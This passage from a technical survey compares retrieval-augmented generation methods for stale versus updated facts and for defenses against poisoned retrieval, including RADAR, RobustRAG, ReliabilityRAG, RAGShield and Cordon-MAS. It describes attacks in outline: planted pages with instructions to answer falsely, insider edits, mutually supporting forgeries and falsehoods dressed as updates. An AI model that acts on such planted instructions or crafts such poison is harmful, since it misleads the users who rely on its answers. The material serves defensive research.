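Favoring recent pages can also remove true ones. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built 96,124 questions from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and a search engine that holds both the old and new versions of the articles. Without a preference for recent pages, the top five results included a page with the current answer 87% of the time and an outdated one 88% of the time. When the search engine marked down older pages, these figures fell to 70% and 50%. The current answer was therefore missing from the results for about another 17% of questions, and no later step can recover a page that the search didn't return.

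Outdated passages that get through still lower accuracy, even if the model can see their dates. Ouyang and colleagues showed each passage's date and told the models to prefer the most current information. With one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of the questions correctly. Adding an outdated passage reduced this to 81%. Putting the newest passages first raised it to 88%, and putting them last lowered it to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the newest passages last (62%) than first (41%), so an operator would have to test the order on each model.

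### Which date counts

A stored page can have several dates. Its text may date from August 2024 although a program collected the copy in July 2025. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models confuse these two dates. In one example, an older version of a Wikipedia page lists an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a newer version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The models saw both versions, each with its text date and collection date, and had to name his team on a particular day in 2025.

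Oh and colleagues then swapped only the collection dates, which were a day apart. Across 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 points when the older version had the collection date that matched the question. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. The newest commercial models mostly avoid this mistake. On 128 pages, the swap changed the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points. But many companies use cheaper models for retrieval and would be safer leaving collection dates out of the prompt.

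A program can also choose which version to give the model. When Oh and colleagues gave the models only the latest version that existed on the date in question, accuracy on questions about the earlier date rose by 15 to 31 points. But this method can miss later corrections. If an editor discovers and corrects a page's error in 2026 about who headed the agency in 2024, a program that answers a question about 2024 from the 2024 version will still repeat the error.

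### Periods of validity

Sometimes an older text is the right one. In a 2014 Thai Supreme Court case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the law at the time didn't include siblings among the eligible recipients. The law has included them since 2015, so a model that reads today's text wrongly answers that the sister should have been paid.

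*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that 51% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. The study gave 13 open models either the text in force on the day of the decision or today's text. Today's text lowered scores by 0.25 points out of 10 when the law had been amended and by 0.79 when it had been repealed. The loss for amended law was small partly because many amendments changed only the wording. Where the rule itself had changed, the loss was 0.45.

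Storing a period with each claim would resolve both the sister's case and the agency's. "A headed the agency until November 2026" doesn't contradict "B has headed it since", just as logicians found when they attached times to sentences. But the old page can't include the end date, because nobody knew when A would leave when the agency published A's name. Somebody has to add the date after learning about B.

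Software can do this automatically. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a commercial system that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as the agency, its head, and A. When a newer claim gives a different value for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the old value without a language model judging which is right. Such a rule must distinguish relations that allow one value from those that allow several, since a new head replaces the old one but a new board member may not.

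Unlike a strict prior check, such a ledger always accepts the newer claim, as the Success postulate requires in the logic of belief change. It therefore accepts every update it receives, but also every false claim that looks newer. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can present falsehoods as updates, so the dates must come from a trusted record.

*ContextNest* (2026) describes one form such a record could take. It gives each version of a document a fingerprint, a number computed from the text, the author, the time, the version's place in the sequence and the fingerprints before it. If someone later backdates a version or changes its recorded author, the fingerprints no longer match. An organization can also require that someone other than the author approve each version. The fingerprints reveal later changes to the history, but an approver can still accept a false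 document, and the record will accurately show when they accepted it.

Even a good record doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test using documents that change over time, 29% of the questions remained unsolved even when the model had the correct document.

### RADAR and the previous answer

A system's earlier answers have dates, unlike the prior in a model's weights. RADAR, the defense by Chen and colleagues, stores its most recent answer to each question. This answer serves the same role as the model's memory does in Astute RAG. When the question comes up again, RADAR checks whether the new pages justify changing the answer.

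Once the model has answered from each page separately, a smaller model compares these answers in pairs and estimates how strongly each pair agrees (M) and contradicts (C), on a scale from 0 to 1. RADAR must now decide which pages to keep. Let y<sub>i</sub> be 1 if it keeps page i and 0 if it discards it. It chooses the combination with the lowest total cost:

$$E(y) = \sum_i \left[\,y_i F_i + (1-y_i) S_i\,\right] + \sum_{i<j} M_{ij}\,|y_i - y_j|$$

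S<sub>i</sub> is the penalty for discarding a page, and is high if the page's answer agrees with many others and the search engine ranked the page near the top. F<sub>i</sub> is the penalty for keeping the page, and is high if its answer contradicts well-supported ones. The last term adds a penalty whenever RADAR keeps one page and discards another that agrees with it.

We can picture this as a network of pipes between two terminals, "keep" and "discard". Each page has a pipe of width S<sub>i</sub> to the first terminal, a pipe of width F<sub>i</sub> to the second, and pipes to the pages that agree with it. RADAR finds the minimum cut, which is the set of pipes with the smallest total width whose removal separates the terminals. It then retains the pages still connected to "keep". Known algorithms find the exact minimum.

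The previous answer joins the network as a memory node. Let π<sub>S</sub> be the average support that this answer had from the pages last time, and π<sub>F</sub> the average contradiction. L<sub>S</sub> and L<sub>F</sub> are the same averages for the new pages. Bayes' rule combines them into the widths of the node's two terminal pipes:

$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{\pi_S L_S}{\pi_S L_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-L_S)}, \qquad F_{\text{old}} = \frac{\pi_F L_F}{\pi_F L_F + (1-\pi_F)(1-L_F)}$$

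Suppose that last month's pages supported "A heads the agency" at 0.9 and contradicted it at 0.05. If this month's pages support it at only 0.05 and contradict it at 0.9, then

$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32, \qquad F_{\text{old}} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

So the pages must reverse almost completely just to make the two weights equal. Other combinations also balance, such as support of 0.01 and contradiction of about 0.63, with the remaining pages neutral. If every page either fully supports or fully contradicts the old answer, the weight against it is greater only when support falls below about 7%, which means at most three pages in 50.

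In the week after B's appointment, perhaps 10 of 50 pages name B. The weights are about 0.97 for keeping A and 0.01 for discarding A. However, RADAR recalculates π<sub>S</sub> and π<sub>F</sub> each round from the latest pages. If A remains the answer that week, the next round starts with values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the weights will favor discarding A once its support falls below 20%. RADAR therefore accepts news that spreads gradually more easily than a sudden change, which could also help a persistent attacker.

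The cut depends on both the terminal weights and the memory node's connections to every page that agrees with it. If RADAR keeps even one page that names A, separating A's memory node from that page adds almost 1 to the cut's total weight, about three times the 0.32 in the example. The pages that name B have their own weights and connections, and RADAR finds the cut with the lowest total weight for the whole network.

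An earlier answer can block a true update, just as a model's memory can. Chen and colleagues describe a failure in which only one genuine page had useful information about that year's winner of a football tournament, and a planted page ranked above it. RADAR discarded the genuine page and kept its outdated answer.

### RADAR on answers that change

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions, such as who the president of the United States is, with a separate answer for each of several years. The answers to about 78% of the questions changed at least once. For each year, they collected the top 50 web pages from Google. They adapted the other methods either by adding the pages from earlier years or by putting the previous answer in the prompt.

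The table gives accuracy without an attack, in percent. InstructRAG has the model write out which documents are useful before it answers.

| Method | DeepSeek, earlier pages added | DeepSeek, previous answer added | GPT-4o | Grok-4-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 70.76 | 70.70 | 56.05 | 44.21 |
| Astute RAG | 73.48 | 64.17 | 58.93 | 25.27 |
| InstructRAG | 73.41 | 83.10 | 72.68 | 46.83 |
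| RobustRAG | 67.50 | 59.88 | 58.46 | 50.03 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.63 | 72.55 | 58.67 | 52.72 |
| RADAR | 74.02 | 74.02 | 61.29 | 56.68 |

RADAR scored higher than ordinary RAG with all three models, so it doesn't appear to reduce clean accuracy. But InstructRAG scored much higher than RADAR in two of the four columns, with 83.10% against 74.02% for DeepSeek and 72.68% against 61.29% for GPT-4o. When nobody is attacking, a simple prompt that includes the previous answer can apparently handle changing facts better than RADAR's network.

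RADAR is more accurate under attack. In the setup where InstructRAG scored 83.10%, a malicious instruction in the first of the 50 pages reduced its accuracy to 57.4%, while RADAR scored 63.6%. With the instruction in the last page, InstructRAG scored 42.2% and RADAR scored 70.1%. Based on these figures, RADAR would give more correct answers overall only if more than about 59% of questions were attacked in the first case, or 25% in the second. RADAR also took 87 seconds per question, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary RAG, and spent most of that time answering from the 50 pages separately.

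The memory node seems to help a great deal. Without an attack, DeepSeek's accuracy was only 54.13% with the version of RADAR that has no memory, 20 points lower than with memory. This is odd, because answers changed between neighboring years about 68% of the time, so the stored answer was usually out of date. But the version with memory also uses a different final prompt, which tells the model to combine the selected answers and not to question them even if they seem outdated. The questions don't mention a year, so a model given pages from 2018 might otherwise answer with a later president from its training data. Part of the gain could therefore come from stopping the model from using its own prior.

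The benchmark's "updates" are often older than the model's knowledge, a weakness it shares with RealTimeQA, where Astute RAG lost so much accuracy. Some of the answer key also looks wrong. It lists Barcelona and Real Madrid as winners of the men's World Cup, a tournament for national teams, probably because the question was meant to be about the Club World Cup.

Chen and colleagues could get closer to an update acceptance rate with their existing data by scoring the years in which an answer changed separately from those in which it stayed the same, and counting how often RADAR repeated the previous answer after a change. Running the versions with and without memory on the same final prompt would then show whether the remembered answer helps the system accept real changes or only helps it resist attacks.

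## Using sources outside the model

RADAR compares new pages with the system's previous answer, which can be out of date. Other defenses check whether the retrieved pages agree with one another, or who published a page and how it reached the collection. Because these defenses don't rely on the system's prior knowledge, they can accept facts the model never learned, but they still handle the first true report of a change poorly.

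### Answering from one page at a time

RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, keeps a planted page from affecting how the model reads the other pages. Suppose A still heads the agency and a search returns five pages. The third page is a forgery that names B, and the other four name A.

1. The model answers the question five times, each time with only one page. If a page doesn't help, the model replies "I don't know" and the system ignores that reply.
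2. A program extracts keywords from the answers and counts how many answers contain each one. A gets 4 and B gets 1. Repeating a name within a page doesn't raise its count.
3. The program drops keywords whose count is below a threshold. If the threshold is 2, B drops out.
4. The model answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the pages. It names A.

For short answers, the default threshold is

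$$\mu = \min(0.2\,n,\ 3)$$

where n is the number of pages that produced an answer. With ten such pages it is 2, but with five it is only 1, so B would survive. The final prompt would then contain both names without their counts, and the model might well choose between them from memory. A version for longer texts uses the prior openly. It adds up the next-token probabilities from all the pages, and if the top two tokens are too close, it uses the token the model would write without any pages.

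RobustRAG's main advantage is that it guarantees a minimum accuracy under attack. With Mistral-7B and ten passages, it provably answers 38% of the RealTimeQA questions correctly, whatever an attacker writes in any one added passage.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG, from Shen and colleagues, also begins by getting one answer from each page and drops the pages that yield "I don't know". A smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of answers is contradictory. If the probability is at least 0.5, the program draws a line between the two pages. In the example, the only lines are those connecting the forgery to each of the other four pages.

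The program then looks for the largest set of pages with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Here, that set is pages 1, 2, 4 and 5. The model reads these four pages together and names A. Five pages have only 32 subsets, and the program can check even the million or so subsets of 20 pages in milliseconds.

If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. Shen and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily get a page to the top of a search engine's results. RobustRAG ignores rank and timestamps because attackers can manipulate them.

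For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two pages each, favoring pages near the top. The model answers from each sample, and the program looks for the largest set of samples whose answers are consistent with each other.

### Clean accuracy

Shen and colleagues tested both methods on the 100 RealTimeQA questions, using ten passages per question. The table gives accuracy in percent without an attack, then with a fabricated page as the first passage.

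| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 64 / 43 | 64 / 51 | 77 / 45 |
| RobustRAG | 56 / 53 | 65 / 61 | 71 / 67 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70 / 70 | 70 / 67 | 76 / 70 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG gained 6 points with two models and lost 1 with the third. RobustRAG lost 8 and 6 points with two models and gained 1 with the third. With 100 questions, differences this small could be due to chance, but Astute RAG lost 21 and 17 points on the same questions with Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out the prior seems to avoid most of that loss.

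The RobustRAG paper reports 71% accuracy for the method's keyword version with a Mistral-7B model, against 69% for ordinary RAG. The paper counts a response as correct if it contains the right answer, while Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers. This difference may explain part of the gap between 71% and 56%.

These scores don't show what happens when old and new pages disagree, because neither paper scores such questions separately.

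### Four old pages and one new one

Now suppose B really does take over, and the agency announces it the same day. A search returns the announcement and four older pages that name A. The counts are the same as in the forgery example, so RobustRAG drops B if the threshold is 2. (If the model's answer from the announcement is "B, who replaced A", that answer also adds to A's count.) ReliabilityRAG keeps the four old pages even if the announcement ranks first, because rank only matters between sets of equal size.

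Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and the attacker controls fewer than half of the pages, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest pages. They assume that honest pages never contradict one another. This assumption fails on the day of the change, when all five pages are honest but one contradicts the other four.

Reading the pages separately also removes context. The announcement may explain why older pages name A, but the separate answers "A" and "B" omit that explanation. Reading the pages together isn't reliable either. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two Qwen models the current version of a fact alongside an unrelated statement, then replaced the unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact. Accuracy fell, and every answer that changed from correct to wrong gave the obsolete value.

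A prompt can instruct the model not to follow the majority. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses one that puts accuracy ahead of "simply agreeing with the majority of sources". But the model then needs another way to judge the pages, and its prior still favors A.

The problem eases as more pages report the change. When ten pages answer the question, B reaches RobustRAG's final prompt once two of them name B, although A's name is still there. ReliabilityRAG switches to B when six pages name B, or five if one of them ranks first.

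With 50 pages, a high rank helps much more. In a test with Mistral-7B, Shen and colleagues planted one malicious page per question and checked whether ReliabilityRAG's sampling version kept it. The page made the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and 1% when it ranked last. The planted pages contained instructions to give a false answer, so they are only roughly comparable to a true announcement. Still, a lone true page probably has a fair chance of being kept if the search engine ranks it first, and very little chance if it ranks near the bottom.

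### Signed documents

Provenance is a record of who issued a document and what has happened to it since. It could let a system accept the agency's announcement because the agency issued it, even if the four older pages contradict it. *SMSR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for recording provenance when a document enters the collection. For any fixed filter that checks only the text, a sufficiently determined attacker can write a false passage that gets through.

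*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for government agencies. The publisher uses a private key to sign a fingerprint of the text, along with the source and the time. The system checks the signature before it adds the document, so it can reject forgeries and altered copies. It also gives each source a trust level, from 0.1 for unsigned documents to 1.0 for official legal texts, and multiplies each document's search score by this level.

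A signature shows who issued a document, but not whether it is true. In Patil's tests, signature checks alone stopped outsiders completely, but insiders with a valid key succeeded on 8% of questions, the same as with no defense. *RAGShield* therefore adds checks on the content of new documents. It flags a document that differs from an authoritative one on the same topic, or one that few existing documents resemble. Patil reasons that real policy changes usually appear in several documents. However, the first document to report a real change would look just as suspicious as a poisoned one.

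One of Patil's simulated attacks raises the standard deduction for a single American taxpayer from $15,000 to $15,500. Congress raised it to $15,750 in 2025. A check on how far the text departs from older documents could hardly block the attack but accept the real increase. Patil reports no false alarms, but all 63 documents added in the test were attacks, and none were real amendments.

Edits that insiders made directly to existing documents also got past the system, and they succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Most government documents don't have signatures yet. Even where they do, the agency's old staff page has a valid signature too, so the record also needs to show when a document stopped applying. This information helped large models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

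A simpler approach is to keep a list of approved documents and filter out text from all others. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested this on British building rules and found no measurable loss of clean accuracy in the main setup. Leaving a genuine amendment off the list didn't measurably reduce accuracy either.

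That result is less reassuring because the system also builds a network of facts from its documents, and the filter didn't inspect the descriptions in that network. The amendment's wording reached the model through these descriptions in 14 of 16 cases, and planted text reached it the same way. Filtering the descriptions would stop more poison, but it would probably also block the amendment until somebody added it to the approved list. Such a list therefore works only if its owner adds real changes quickly.

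Provenance can also help after a system gives a false answer. Two of the four defenses that Xu and colleagues place in this category trace a false answer back to the passages responsible for it. With such tracing, an operator could accept new pages more readily and remove any that turn out to be false.

### Source reputation

Most web pages have no signature, so a system may have to estimate how reliable their publishers are. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each page's similarity to the question by a fixed weight, such as 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news and 0.35 for unknown sources. The paper states that these weights are assumed, not learned from data. Suppose an old government page naming A has a similarity of 0.80 and a newspaper report naming B has 0.90. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.675, so the outdated page ranks first.

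Reputation can also give some sources more votes than others. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) uses this kind of weighted vote, and notes that it beats a simple majority if the reliability estimates are good. To see what this does to a lone announcement, suppose A and B are equally likely at first and the sources make mistakes independently. If the agency's website is right 99% of the time and the publishers of the four old pages are right 70% of the time, then

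$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.3^4}{0.99 \times 0.3^4 + 0.01 \times 0.7^4} \approx 0.77$$

The system then accepts the announcement. But if the four publishers are right 90% of the time, the probability that the announcement is true falls to about 1.5%. More reliable publishers therefore make the system less likely to accept the news, which is absurd, since their pages were correct when they appeared.

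The mistake is assuming that the four pages are independent. They are all out of date for the same reason, so they should count as little more than one source. Treating them as a single source that is right 90% of the time raises the probability of B to 92%.

A reputation system can also shut out true information from sources with little reputation. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested an AI agent's memory with plainly worded false statements. They made up only 1.2% of the stored text but reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. The product's default preference for trusted channels made no measurable difference, because the false statements gained more from resembling the questions than they lost from low trust.

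A stronger preference for trusted sources raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a collection where most untrusted text was harmless. But when the correct evidence itself came through an untrusted channel, the ranking dropped all of it for all 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%. If a local newspaper is the first to report the drainage board's new chairman, the ranking could drop its report in the same way. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many results can come from each kind of source, instead of lowering scores, but hasn't built such a system.

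### Searching for more reports

A system that finds one page naming B can search for others. This helps only if other people have reported the change and checked it for themselves. On the first day there may be no such reports. Ten news sites may also have copied the same press release, whether real or forged.

*Cordon-MAS* looks for this kind of support among the pages it has already retrieved. One model turns the pages into short claims, and an auditor scores the risk of each claim:

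$$R = I \times (1 - S)$$

S, a claim's support, is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. I, its influence, measures how much the answer changes if the claim is removed. The auditor rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65. This targets claims with little support and a lot of influence, but breaking news also fits that description. If no other page names B, S is 0, and the auditor rejects the announcement whenever its influence is above 0.65.

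Attackers can manufacture support too. In Metales and Grabenheinrich's test of trusted sources for held-back claims, sets of planted documents that supported one another got past the auditor 70% of the time. In another test, five planted documents per question presented false claims as corrections of an earlier view. This attack succeeded on 26% of scientific claims, compared with 2% for the main attack, even though the auditor now also used the model's own knowledge to judge plausibility. So when *Cordon-MAS* could no longer rely on agreement between sources, it fell back on a prior check.

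### Showing both answers

If the evidence is inconclusive, the system can report the disagreement. It might reply, "The agency's website has listed B as its head since December 1, 2026. Four older pages, the latest from October, list A." The dates make the update easy to understand, and the user can check the website.

Cattan and colleagues recommend replies that present both sides only for differences of opinion. For a factual question, such a reply makes most sense when the system can't tell an update from a lie.

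To test MADAM-RAG, Wang and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. Models from 2024 did this unevenly. On questions about people and things that share a name, without planted falsehoods, GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% with ordinary RAG, 63% with MADAM-RAG, and only 15% with Astute RAG, which tries to choose a single answer. On RAMDocs, which adds false and irrelevant pages, the best score among three models was 34.4%. Newer models may do much better. These tests score only the text of a reply, not whether it helps a reader decide.

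A reply can also cite the wrong source. Two of He's questions asked which official document set a particular value, and the system never named the right one. Having a program copy names and dates from the document's record is probably safer than having the model write them.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) adds conflict notes, the sources used and a statement of confidence to its answers. The paper also proposes a score that gives 35% of the weight to correctness and 50% to detecting and resolving conflicts. This score favors systems with a separate conflict step, as the paper acknowledges, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

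At the rate of conflict in Astute RAG's tests, reporting every conflict would also put a warning on about one reply in five, and users might stop reading the warnings. Showing both answers also shows users the attacker's claim. Someone who forges letters in B's name may benefit even from a reply saying that B might be the new head. If the conflict is over which bank account to pay, the system should probably decline to answer.

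### Declining to answer

Asking a model to be careful doesn't ensure that it declines to answer when it should. *Cordon-MAS* tested a prompt that told the model to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and prefer "I don't know" when documents disagreed. The attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes noted a contradiction while reasoning but still endorsed the false claim. A separate program that blocks answers is more dependable, but it can block far too many of them.

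In He's experiment, one layer of the defense compared each answer with the evidence it cited and withheld the answer if the evidence didn't confirm it. Every configuration with this layer refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 points. In the main experiment, the layer never identified a contradiction. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them, so the low attack success rate came from refusals rather than from detecting false claims.

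*Cordon-MAS* had a better trade-off. Without an attack, it refused 40% of questions, and about 49% of its replies were correct and 11% wrong. Ordinary RAG answered everything and got about 53% right and 47% wrong. If a refusal counts as zero, a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as −c, refusing is better when

$$49 - 11c > 53 - 47c, \qquad \text{or } c > 0.11$$

So refusing was worthwhile even if a wrong answer did only about a ninth as much harm as a right answer did good. This result depends on ordinary RAG's poor performance in the test. If ordinary RAG had been right 90% of the time, and the defense had answered 60% of the questions, all correctly, refusing would have been worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than three times as much harm as a right answer did good.
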